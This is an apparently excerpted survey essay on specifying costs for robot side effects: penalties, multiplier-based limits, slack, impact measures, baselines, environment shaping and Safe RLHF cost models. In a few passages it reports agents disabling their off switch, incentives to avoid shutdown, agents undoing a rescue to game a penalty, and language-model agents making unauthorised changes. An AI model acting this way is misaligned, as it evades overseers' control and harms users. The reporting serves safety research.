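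*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a continuous choice, where the aim is to minimize cos(x) while keeping sin(x) below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. One can think of x as a robot's speed, cos(x) as the time it loses and sin(x) as the damage it does. If the penalty per unit of damage is below 1, the best choice is full speed with maximum damage, and if it is above 1, the best choice is the slowest speed with no damage. No penalty produces x ≈ 0.52, which is the best choice when the damage limit is 0.5.

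The simple update rule for λ fails on this problem too, because for every fixed λ the best speed is still one of the two extremes. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes λ respond to the current violation as well as accumulated ones. With enough damping, their method found the right answer at every limit they tested.

A robot can do better than the middle route by choosing at random between the other two. If it takes the fast route half the time and the clean route otherwise, it averages 15 steps and 1.5 stains, both fewer than on the middle route. If it takes the fast route two-thirds of the time, it averages 13.3 steps and exactly two stains, which is the limit. Whenever no penalty would select a policy, some random mix of other policies takes fewer steps and causes fewer side effects on average.

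A fixed penalty doesn't reliably produce the right mix either. At 3⅓ steps per stain, the fast and clean routes tie, so the robot could take the fast one and leave three stains every day. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows with a simple example that in some problems with limits, no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best policy, so the usual multiplier methods can fail too.

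Their solution is to make the multipliers part of the state and keep updating them while the robot works. In the room above, suppose the robot adds the number of stains minus 2 to λ after every delivery. It takes the fast route whenever λ is below 3⅓, which raises λ by 1 each time. Once λ reaches 4, the robot takes the clean route and λ drops to 2. From then on, it repeats a cycle of two fast deliveries and one clean one, averaging two stains and 13.3 steps per delivery. The multiplier keeps changing throughout this cycle, as it should in this case.

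### Two stains on average or two at most

An owner who asked for no more than two stains may be surprised to find three after most deliveries. The robot has still kept to the limit, because the limit defined above applies to the average number of stains per delivery.

If every stain were equally bad to her, she would have no reason to complain. She would also have no reason to want the middle route, since one of the other two is better at any fixed penalty per stain. If she prefers the middle route to both, the third stain must be worse for her than the first two, perhaps because she can hide two under the furniture. A limit on each delivery captures this preference, but a limit on the average or a fixed penalty per stain does not.

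*Saute RL* (2022) replaces the average with a stricter requirement, that the agent keep to the limit "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. It does so by adding information to the state. The delivery robot would similarly need to know how many stains it has already left to tell whether it may risk another.

Such a strict limit can greatly reduce the agent's reward, or be impossible to meet, when actions have uncertain results. In the box-pushing task of Srivastava and colleagues, one move in ten slides the robot into a neighbouring square. A robot that must never touch the rug would also have to avoid every square next to it, and if the only path to the goal runs along the edge of the rug, no policy meets the limit.

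### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues write about deep learning in general, where developers use limits for things like fairness and memory use as well as safety. They argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They give two reasons besides the problem of solutions that no penalty selects.

One problem is that a good penalty is hard to find. In one example, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a method with a multiplier can meet the requirement in one. In another example, the average predicted probability of a certain class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. Fourteen left the probability at 54% or less, and six raised it to 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of the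 same 20 numbers worked as the multiplier's step size η. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty that came closest to the target.

Ramirez and colleagues expect that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a penalty that works, so this comparison doesn't rule one out. It does show that, unlike a penalty, a step size can be off by a large factor without changing which problem the program solves.

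Their other reason is accountability. Lowering a penalty weakens a safety requirement but looks like routine tuning. Other people can check whether a stated limit is met, and a developer who relaxes it has to do so openly. An owner can also count the stains after a delivery and compare them with her limit of two, but she can't tell from the count whether the robot used a penalty of 10.

A multiplier can also show that a limit is impossible to meet. If every route left a severe stain and the limit were zero, λ would keep rising. Ramirez and colleagues describe this as a useful warning sign. A robot with a fixed penalty would choose the least bad route and give no sign that the owner had hoped for a better one.

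Limits have several problems, most of which Ramirez and colleagues discuss. Training with a multiplier can oscillate or diverge, and the damping that prevents this has its own settings. The program also has to estimate from a sample how far it is from the limit, so λ fluctuates. This is especially a problem for rare accidents, because a robot may need thousands of runs to find out whether it causes one accident per thousand runs or two. And a robot that keeps to its limit in the rooms where it trained may exceed it in a new one. Ramirez and colleagues reply that much the same uncertainty about new situations affects penalties, which seems right but doesn't make the problem any smaller.

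For side effects, the most important objection is that avoiding many of them is not a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for "soft preferences" and for things with no clear threshold. Avoiding the side effects that Saisubramanian and colleagues deal with, such as dirt on a rug, is a soft preference. By Ramirez and colleagues' standard, the stains in most of these examples call for a penalty, and limits are for injuries and crashes.

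Crashes are a good reason to use limits. Hardly anyone would guess a collision penalty like the 180,000 that Knox and colleagues calculated for one reward function. A designer could instead take a maximum crash rate from accident statistics and let the Lagrange multiplier set the penalty.

### The task first, then the damage

An owner can limit how much task performance she gives up to reduce damage, instead of limiting the damage itself. Saisubramanian and colleagues do this with a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only for words with the same first letter. Likewise, the robot considers side effects only when choosing between policies that do the task equally well.

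A strict order of this kind would help very little, because a route that avoids the rug is rarely exactly as fast as one that crosses it. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore add a slack δ. The robot

- finds the highest task reward it could get if it ignored side effects,
- keeps every policy whose task reward is at most δ lower,
- chooses the one with the smallest penalty for side effects, and
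- breaks ties in favour of the task.

On the three routes, the result depends on the slack as follows.

| Slack in steps | Routes the robot considers | Route it takes | Regret by the owner's true costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | A | A | 1 |
| 4 to under 12 | A and B | B | 0 |
| 12 or more | A, B and C | C | 3 |

The robot needs only a ranking in which a severe stain is worse than a mild one and a mild one is worse than none. Any numbers in that order lead to the same choice. The largest slack that gives route B is about three times the smallest, so the owner also has plenty of room for error. If she instead states penalties and gets both wrong by the same factor, the largest factor that gives route B is only twice the smallest.

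The order alone is enough here because no route has more than one stain. Choosing between two severe stains and three mild ones would require numbers. The method can rank more than two objectives, so the owner could tell the robot to minimise severe stains first and mild ones second. But then the robot would accept any number of mild stains to avoid one severe stain, as long as the slack allowed it.

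Saisubramanian and colleagues also give a practical reason for keeping the two objectives separate. The designers of a self-driving car have carefully tested its existing model, for instance to make sure it yields to pedestrians. If they rewrote the reward to include splashing, they might break behavior that worked, and they would have to take the car off the road to test it again. A separate penalty function leaves the part of the model that concerns the task unchanged.

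The method doesn't actually apply the slack to whole policies in the way described above. It allows the robot a loss of (1 − γ)δ in each state, where γ is the discount factor. This guarantees that the total loss stays within the slack, because

(1 − γ)δ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ.

But the guarantee has to hold even if the robot uses its full allowance at every step, so the allowance is tiny. This is why the robot in the earlier test by Srivastava and colleagues never wrapped its box to protect the rug. Wrapping cost 5 and the slack was also 5, but with γ = 0.99 the allowance in each state was only 0.05. On the three routes, where the robot chooses at the door, a slack of 12 with γ = 0.95 would leave an allowance of 0.6, too little even for route B.

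Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by applying the slack to the whole run and combining it with limits on the damage. The robot maximises task reward within those limits, so the slack can't change which policy is best. The slack only matters if the best policy within the limits loses too much task reward, in which case the program reports that there is no solution. The owner then knows that she has to loosen the limits or allow more slack.

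The limits apply to the damage the robot predicts, which can differ from the damage it does. When Srivastava and colleagues set the limit to zero in one set of driving tests, the car still drove fast through a puddle in about 5 of 10,000 simulated runs. They describe their solution as approximate because the learned model of side effects may not be fully accurate.

### How much slack to allow

Saisubramanian and colleagues generally expect the user to set the slack, but they also give an algorithm that calculates it. The algorithm finds the best task reward while ignoring side effects, then disables every action that causes a side effect and finds the best task reward again. The difference between the two rewards is the smallest slack that lets the robot avoid all side effects. If the robot can't complete the task without the disabled actions, the side effects are unavoidable and the algorithm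 returns infinity.

Of the three routes, the fastest takes 10 steps, and the fastest harmless one takes 22. The algorithm therefore sets the slack to 12, and the robot takes route C, which the owner likes least. The algorithm correctly calculates how much extra time it takes to avoid all damage, but the owner may not have wanted to know that. Saisubramanian and colleagues tell users to choose a smaller slack if the calculated one is more than they can tolerate, which again requires the owner to state a number.

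They also point out that the robot will use all its slack for even a minor improvement. In their example, a slack of 25% of the best task reward leaves an expected penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% removes it. With the larger slack, the robot will always give up the additional 25%, although many users wouldn't want it to. On the three routes, the robot uses its last 8 steps of slack to avoid a mild stain that is only as bad as 5 steps. It would do the same to avoid a scuff that nobody would notice.

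In experiments with avoidable side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack rose, while the cost of the task hardly changed. They conclude that the calculated slack is reasonable. It was reasonable in their experiments, but more because of the layouts than the algorithm, since avoiding all damage typically added no more than 15% to the cost of the task. In the three-route example, the calculated slack is 120% of that cost.

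*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* reports that changing the slack made no difference with some kinds of feedback. That is what one would expect from a robot that hasn't learned where the damage happens, because extra time doesn't help it avoid those places. Too small a slack can also prevent the robot from following a person's demonstration, if the detour she shows it takes more extra time than the slack allows.

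When a side effect is unavoidable, the algorithm returns infinity, so the researchers used a slack of 15% because that had been about enough in the other layouts. With route C blocked, this slack allows only 1.5 steps more than the shortest route, so the robot would take route A and leave a severe stain, although 4 extra steps would have reduced it to a mild one.

### The exchange rate behind a limit

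A limit or a slack is also a number, and each implies an exchange rate between time and damage. With a slack of 8 steps, the robot will take 8 extra steps to prevent the faintest scuff but will not take 9 to save an heirloom, though the owner never said she wanted either.

Limits lead to similarly odd choices. In the room with the fast, middle and clean routes, a robot that may leave at most two stains per delivery takes 7 extra steps to avoid the third stain, but won't take another 3 to avoid the remaining two. In the example with routes A, B and C, a robot that may leave one mild stain and no severe ones correctly takes route B. But it would still take B if C were only 2 steps longer than B, even though the owner considers a mild stain as bad as 5 steps. If B took 100 steps instead of 14, the robot would take route C, which is clean and takes 22 steps. The owner would prefer route A, which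 is better by the equivalent of 2 steps once its stains are counted. If C were also blocked, the robot would take the 100-step route B rather than A.

The implied exchange rate therefore changes from room to room, while a penalty stays the same. If an owner has a fixed penalty in mind and can state it, it is better to give the robot that penalty. The argument for limits and slacks is that they can be easier to state, though whether they are depends on where the number comes from.

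A limit is easiest to specify when something outside the owner's preferences sets it. If the box has to arrive before a van leaves in 15 minutes and the shortest route takes 10, the slack is 5 minutes. A law or a lease may set a limit on damage. A limit of zero is also easy to state, and people who say that a car must never splash a pedestrian usually haven't weighed the splash against anything. They may reconsider when they see how slowly the car drives, but then they have a concrete case to think about.

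Another advantage is that the owner doesn't have to convert between minutes and stains before she answers, because a slack is in minutes and a limit is in stains. Asking for the longest delay she would accept also fits the survey described earlier, in which people said they were willing to put up with a slower machine.

The advantage is much smaller when no outside requirement sets the limit. An owner choosing between one stain per week and three has to imagine how much slower the robot would be under each limit, which is the same comparison that made the penalty difficult to choose. She might have better information, though. In the example with the repeating cycle, λ fluctuates around 3⅓, the average number of steps the robot gives up for each stain it avoids. A robot could show her this figure after a week of work, and she could tighten the limit if it seemed low or relax the limit if it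 seemed high.

### Limits learned from approval

A robot can't obey a limit on stains unless it knows what a stain is. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that the limit is known and have the robot learn from feedback which actions count towards it. After watching a whole run, an evaluator marks each segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and as safe otherwise.

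The robot has to work out which action made a segment unsafe. Chirra and colleagues give every action in a segment the label of the whole segment. They then estimate the probability that an action is safe as the share of its appearances that were in safe segments, and the robot treats any action below one half as unsafe.

If a robot has crossed a clean patch of floor beside a rug 100 times and gone on to the rug in the same segment 70 times, the patch has a score of 0.3 and counts as unsafe. The rug never appears in a safe segment, so its score is 0. With enough correct labels, the rule marks every unsafe action as unsafe, but it may also mark harmless ones. A policy that stays within the limit according to the learned count therefore also does so in reality, but it may be too cautious. Shorter segments reduce the error but take more work to label.

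Chirra and colleagues tested the method in 11 simulated tasks, with a program that gave perfect feedback. In seven of them, its average task reward came within about 80% of the best run of a robot that knew the true costs, which is a demanding comparison. But in the four hardest tasks, where a robot had to get around small obstacles, the evaluator had to label every step. In one comparison of ways to choose runs for labelling, the method needed about 1,950 answers.

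Chirra and colleagues reused the costs learned by a simple simulated robot to train a four-legged one on the same two tasks. The four-legged robot earned somewhat less reward than a robot trained on the true costs, but kept to the limit slightly better.

To make up for excessive caution, they also tried raising the limit by a constant. In the one task where they tested this, larger constants led to higher task reward. But nobody knows in advance how much is safe to add, and the raised limit is no longer the number the owner stated.

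*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) also removes the need for a known limit, and argues that a fixed one is often wrong anyway. For example, briefly leaving a lane to avoid a pothole is fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so no single limit on seconds outside the lane is right. Instead, a person accepts or rejects a run, or the part of it up to some point. A run that has become unacceptable stays unacceptable, whatever happens later.

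The robot learns to give each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies these factors to predict the chance that a run is still acceptable. If the factors for four steps are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 1, the chance is 45%, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. The robot then looks for the best policy for which a share d of runs is acceptable. Low and colleagues set d to 0.9.

This would suit the owner who wanted the middle route. If she rejects every delivery with three stains and accepts the others, the robot can take the middle route 90% of the time and the fast one 10% of the time, for an average of 16.3 steps. It can no longer make up for two bad deliveries with one spotless one. She also never has to state the limit of two stains, because her decisions to accept or reject deliveries imply it.

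Low and colleagues report that their method learned to keep to hidden limits in 12 simulated tasks, with far fewer labels than another method that was given neither the costs nor the limit. They derived these labels from the simulators' own costs and added only a small study with human feedback. Their method still needs a number, d, although a percentage of acceptable runs is probably easier to choose than a penalty. At 90%, one run in ten may be unacceptable, and the robot treats a rejected run with three stains the same as one with thirty. An owner with a true requirement would want 100%, but the method can't target exactly 100% because each factor it predicts is slightly below 1.

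## Costs computed from the environment

Penalties, severity labels and limits all depend on somebody telling the robot which effects are bad. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by calculating a cost with an impact measure, a formula that scores how much a robot changes its surroundings. The owner then doesn't have to think of the vase or the rug beforehand.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss measures that fit one general pattern. In the notation used here, the robot maximises

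R_T(s) − β · d(s, b),

where s is the state the robot has brought about, b is the baseline (the state to compare it with), d measures the difference and β is the penalty weight. Nobody has to price vases, rugs and pedestrians separately, but a designer still has to choose b, d and β.

### Three measures of a broken vase

Suppose a vase stands in a robot's way. If we ignore the robot's own position, the room has three possible states, with the vase on the floor, on a shelf or broken. Moving the vase between the floor and the shelf takes one step in either direction. Breaking it also takes one step, but it can't be mended.

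Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measures which conditions the robot could still bring about. If the fastest way from s to condition x takes n steps, its reachability R(s; x) is γⁿ, and if there is no way, it is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

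d(s, b) = average over all x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Attainable utility preservation, the measure that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife, looks at goals instead of conditions. The designer supplies or randomly generates some goals unrelated to the task, and the penalty for action a is

average over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could earn from goal i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing.

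The future-task method, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), pays a bonus for leaving the room fit for whatever the robot may have to do next. In a room without chance events, the bonus at the end of the current task is

β · average over all future tasks i of γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ).

The robot would need nᵢ steps to complete task i from the state in which it left the room, and n′ᵢ steps if it had done nothing from the start. Taking the larger number means the robot gets no extra reward for making a future task easier than it would have been had the robot done nothing.

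The table uses γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and takes the three conditions of the vase as the goals and future tasks.

| What the robot does | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty | Future-task bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase alone | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Moves it to the shelf | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Breaks it | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

By all three measures, breaking the vase is far worse than moving it, although nobody specified that the vase matters. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses, so its penalty for moving the vase is twice that of relative reachability. Breaking the vase lowers the future-task bonus by 0.63, the same amount as the relative reachability penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show that the future-task bonus and relative reachability create the same incentives in deterministic environments.

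A simpler measure would depend only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline, so breaking one vase would have the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In one of the 2018 experiments, an agent had to push a box out of its way and could not fully undo any push. With the simpler measure, it took the shortest path and jammed the box permanently into a corner. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it pushed the box to a spot where it could still be moved.

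### What to compare the room with

Nothing in this room moves unless the robot moves it, so the starting state and the result of doing nothing are the same. In other environments they differ, as when Krakovna and colleagues tested a robot in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have changed the room irreversibly.

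Turner and colleagues saw a similar failure on a larger scale. They penalized one SafeLife agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. The agent did little damage in levels where nothing else changed, but in levels where new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

Another baseline is the state the room would be in now if the robot had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but can penalize the robot for completing its task. Suppose the vase is on a conveyor belt and the robot's task is to take it off before it falls. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation. The attainable utility measure gives a penalty of 0.67, the same as for breaking a vase that was safe. In the 2018 experiments, agents with this baseline often collected their reward for the rescue and then put the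 vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline, which Turner and others introduced in earlier work, compares the room only with how it would be if the robot had skipped its latest action. The robot is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing the rescue. To detect delayed damage, such as a vase breaking after being dropped from a tall building, the program also has to simulate what happens after the action.

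Even this fails in an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The stepwise penalty penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore go back to comparing with what would have happened if the robot had never acted.

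Lindner and colleagues point out that an owner wants the robot to undo some of its effects, like the open door, but not others, like the rescue. The existing baselines encourage it to undo both kinds or neither. The 2020 paper proposes to keep rewarding the robot as long as the task stays done, so that it won't undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off.

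Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, a car that does nothing crashes, which would spill any coffee on board, so the stepwise baseline gives the driving agent no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a different reference that Kosoy proposed in 2021, an agent that leaves every decision to a person. Kosoy's reference is for judging performance, but it might also make a better baseline for a car if the person is alert.

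### Welcome changes

An impact measure records how much has changed, regardless of whether anyone minds. In an example by Lindner and colleagues, an agent runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless. No penalty weight corrects this, because the agent shuts down the plant if the weight is high and still chooses the toxic reaction if it is lower. If the agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

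One response is to penalise only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and averages the negative changes in several estimates of value. But losing options doesn't always harm the owner, who would want a rotten apple thrown away even though this can't be undone.

Ignoring gains can also be dangerous. In another of the 2018 experiments, an agent could disable its off switch. When the baseline was a robot that never acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for every change did not. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every change can also hinder desirable ones, so neither version is clearly better.

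For software agents, the user's instructions can determine which changes count as side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, and counted any change the user had not authorised as a side effect. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. An authorised change doesn't count against the agent, however large. But somebody had to define what was authorised in each task, and the rate does not measure how bad the changes were.

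### How much there is still to ask

The formulas have an advantage over penalties because they don't require a list of side effects. But people still need to say how bad one effect is compared with another, because the formulas weight effects arbitrarily.

Suppose the room also has a rug, which is either clean or permanently stained. Together, the vase and the rug can be in six conditions. Without discounting, a stain puts three of the six out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the vase puts four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.67. Breaking the vase has the larger penalty only because the vase has three possible conditions and the rug has two. If the designer's description of the room distinguished ten places on the shelf, the penalty for breaking the vase would rise to 0.92 and the penalty for staining the rug would stay at 0.5.

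Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring back the questions the formula was supposed to avoid.

Attainable utility preservation similarly depends on the choice of goals. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues needed only one goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration of the levels. When they used a cruder random goal instead, the agent that removed patterns did about as much damage as an agent with no penalty.

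The penalty weight, β, still has to convert the result into steps. Suppose moving the vase takes one extra step and walking round it takes four. If the relative reachability penalty counts once, the robot breaks the vase when β is below about 1.7, moves it when β is between 1.7 and 90, and walks round it when β is higher. A rough guess at β is good enough here. But if the vase is too heavy to move, the room has only two possible states, with the vase either intact or broken, and breaking it has a penalty of 0.5. A robot with a β of 30 will then make a detour of 14 steps to spare the vase but not one of 16, regardless of how valuable the vase is.

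Researchers have several ways of choosing the weight. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. This works in a test because the researchers specified those preferences themselves, but nobody has written them down for a house.

Their 2020 paper uses the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task. This rule doesn't require anyone to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a side effect, but it sets no limit on delay. In the example of three routes across a room, the rule would lead the robot to take the clean 22-step route, which the owner likes least, if the measure registers both stains.

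Designers also often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights can be so narrow that the designer goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The SafeLife agents that gave up on their task showed what can happen when the weight is too high.

More recent methods still require these choices. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weight times the rate of harm relative to a reference action, and a designer has to set the weight and choose the reference action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically until bad outcomes occur no more often than a target rate, but the user has to choose the target, and the method needs some way to recognise bad outcomes.

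### Preferences inferred from the state of the room

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues treat the starting state as evidence of what people want. Turner and colleagues explain the idea with an example: if a room contains intact vases, people must have gone out of their way to avoid them, so the robot should too. Like inverse reward design, the method learns from something a person has already done.

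Inferring preferences from the state of the environment could distinguish between effects that an impact measure treats alike. An intact vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been walking round it for months, whereas one in a locked cabinet is much weaker evidence of anyone's preferences, because it would be intact even if nobody cared. The hallway also gives a rough idea of how much effort the vase is worth, since people who take two extra steps round it every day presumably think it is worth at least that much trouble. But this estimate is only a minimum, and it is measured in people's steps rather than the robot's.

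The inference requires a model of what people could have done and how the room would look if they had not cared. It also has little evidence to use when an object is new. Because the method uses the starting state as its baseline, Krakovna and colleagues think it would also lead a robot to interfere with changes that other people make, as in the sushi restaurant, though they did not test this.

### Costs to other people

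The future-task method protects tasks that the robot itself could do, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Both methods can therefore miss harm to people whose abilities differ from the agent's. A tall robot that puts a vase on a high shelf can easily take it down again, but a short owner can no longer use it.

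Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, base the cost on what other agents, including people, can achieve afterwards. When the robot finishes in state s′, its last reward is

α₁ · (its own reward) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

V(s′) is the total reward that others can expect from that state under one possible account of what they want, and P(V) is the probability that this account is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the robot's task counts compared with everyone else's. Other versions of the formula use the worst case instead of the average, or ignore improvements so that the robot earns nothing for helping.

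The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen where every action cost each agent 1. A robot that ignored others took its salad ingredients and left the fridge open, which ruined the remaining food. A considerate robot avoided this, and so did one that considered only its own future tasks. In two other scenarios, where the next cook had different abilities from the robot, the considerate robot sometimes did less harm than one that considered only its own future tasks. The considerate robot could also do the next cook a favour.

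With both coefficients at 1, the trade-off is easy to understand, because the robot will take one extra step to save someone else more than one, ignoring discounting. No one has to choose a penalty for leaving the fridge open. But someone has to supply V, which requires knowing what the next person will want to do and how much they value it. A stain on the rug delays nobody, so it carries no penalty unless V includes the owner's wish for a clean rug, and then she has to say how strong that wish is.

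The formula could also give the robot a reason never to finish, since the robot receives the penalty for harming others only at the end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy still finishes if there is no discounting, every action carries a penalty and the task can be completed. They assume that the others act only after the robot has finished and don't change their behaviour in response to it.

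### Moving the rug

Sometimes the owner can simply roll up the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The robot knows nothing about side effects and plans only for its task. It shows a person some sample runs, and the person looks for a small change to the surroundings that prevents the damage. The value of a change is

(penalty before) − (penalty after) − (cost of the change).

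After each proposed change, the robot makes a new plan on an updated map. If it can no longer do its task well enough, or the damage doesn't decrease, the person drops the change and tries another. Some changes don't affect the robot's plan. For example, if its map shows only its own position and the box, covering the rug doesn't change its route.

The method works only if the person is able and allowed to change the surroundings and can predict the robot's behaviour from a few runs. The robot doesn't have to learn anything, and the method can prevent damage that would otherwise be unavoidable.

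In the box-pushing tests, dirtying the rug or knocking over a vase had a penalty of 5. The simulated person could choose from 24 changes to the room, such as moving the vase for a cost of 1 or laying a protective sheet for 0.2 per square. After seeing at most five runs, it found a change that prevented all side effects without slowing the robot down, whether or not the robot could have avoided them itself. A robot that learned from approval failed the same tests because its description of the room didn't include the rug and it wasn't allowed to take a longer route.

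In a driving task with potholes, shaping prevented all damage after ten sample runs if the program could consider every possible change, but some damage remained when it could consider only four. The car also needed a slack of 25%, since some of the changes were lower speed limits.

Shaping still uses a penalty in the same units as the cost of the change, but it often works even if the penalty is very inaccurate. Suppose a robot that ignores stains takes the 10-step route and leaves a severe stain each time, which is as bad as 10 steps. Laying a sheet is as much trouble to the owner as 50 steps of the robot's time, but the sheet lasts for 100 deliveries, so this comes to half a step per delivery. The owner only needs to know that a severe stain is worse than half a step.

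Surveys by Saisubramanian and others found that people are generally willing to make minor changes of this kind. But a permanent change can interfere with other tasks or cause new side effects. The tests also did not include real people, who might choose worse changes than the program did.

A robot could also learn from which objects a person moves. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, replay a robot's movement while a person rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. When a laptop and a cup stand side by side, a person who moves only the laptop shows the robot which of the two she was worried about, which she couldn't do by pulling the robot's arm away.

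In their simulated test of this case, one of the four learning models identified the laptop from changes to the scene, but none did from corrections to the arm. The researchers made all the changes themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. They also suggest that a person could move an object just far enough to make the robot's path acceptable. That distance would indicate how much she cares about the object compared with the cost of moving, without her naming a number, but they leave this for future work.

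## Harm scores and point values in language-model training

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. If people judge only how helpful the replies are, the reward leaves out harm, much as the box-pushing robot's reward left out the rug. For example, a clear, complete answer to an innocent question about hiring may still repeat a stereotype about some applicants.

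When a user asks for something harmful, the harm is misuse rather than a side effect, so someone other than the user has to set the penalty. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A reply that answers in full is both more helpful and more harmful than one that doesn't. Unlike the robot, which can carry its box around the rug, a language model cannot fulfil this request harmlessly.

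Another difference is that the task reward is a helpfulness score learned from comparisons, which has no natural unit such as steps or minutes. The exchange rate has to relate two learned scores, and few people would know what a point on either is worth.

### Separate questions about help and harm

Dai and colleagues didn't ask anyone for that exchange rate. Their crowdworkers first labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and a reply was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm or financial crime. They then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

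Crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% agreement) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). The researchers also approved at least 90% of the separate judgments they checked, compared with less than 80% of the single preferences. This fits the idea that people find it harder to weigh helpfulness against safety than to judge either one alone.

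However, the researchers chose the crowdworkers by giving about 200 people a qualifying test and keeping only the 70 whose answers matched their own at least 90% of the time. The annotation team found the separation artificial at first, so the researchers wrote guides to explain it.

### How the labels give the cost a zero

From the helpfulness comparisons, Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model. From the harm comparisons and the labels, they trained a cost model C, which gives each reply a number. For a pair in which reply w is more harmful than reply l, training reduces the loss

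−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w · C(w)) − log σ(s_l · C(l)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s is +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is small if the more harmful reply has the higher cost. The other two are small if unsafe replies have costs above zero and safe ones have costs below it.

Suppose w is unsafe with a cost of 2 and l is safe with a cost of −1. The loss is about 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.49. If the model adds 5 to both costs, the first term stays the same because the gap between the replies is still 3, but the last term rises to about 4 because the safe reply now has a cost of 4. Comparisons alone can't show whether both replies are acceptable or both are unacceptable, so the safety labels are needed to set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe costs.

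The cost still depends partly on how easily labellers recognise harm, so it isn't quite a measure of severity. Dai and colleagues interpret the labels as comparisons with an imaginary reply on the border between safe and unsafe. Under that assumption, a cost of 2 means that a labeller would call the reply unsafe with probability σ(2), or about 88%. A crude insult that everybody recognises could therefore have a higher cost than subtly dangerous medical advice that half the labellers miss. The comparisons can correct this only if labellers often see such replies side by side, which requires both replies to answer the same prompt.

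### A limit on the average cost

Dai and colleagues would have liked every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. As with the robot's limit on stains, a multiplier λ converts the limit into a penalty. Their update rule is

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit).

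The logarithm keeps λ above zero. In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost 5 points over the limit would raise λ to about 1.05.

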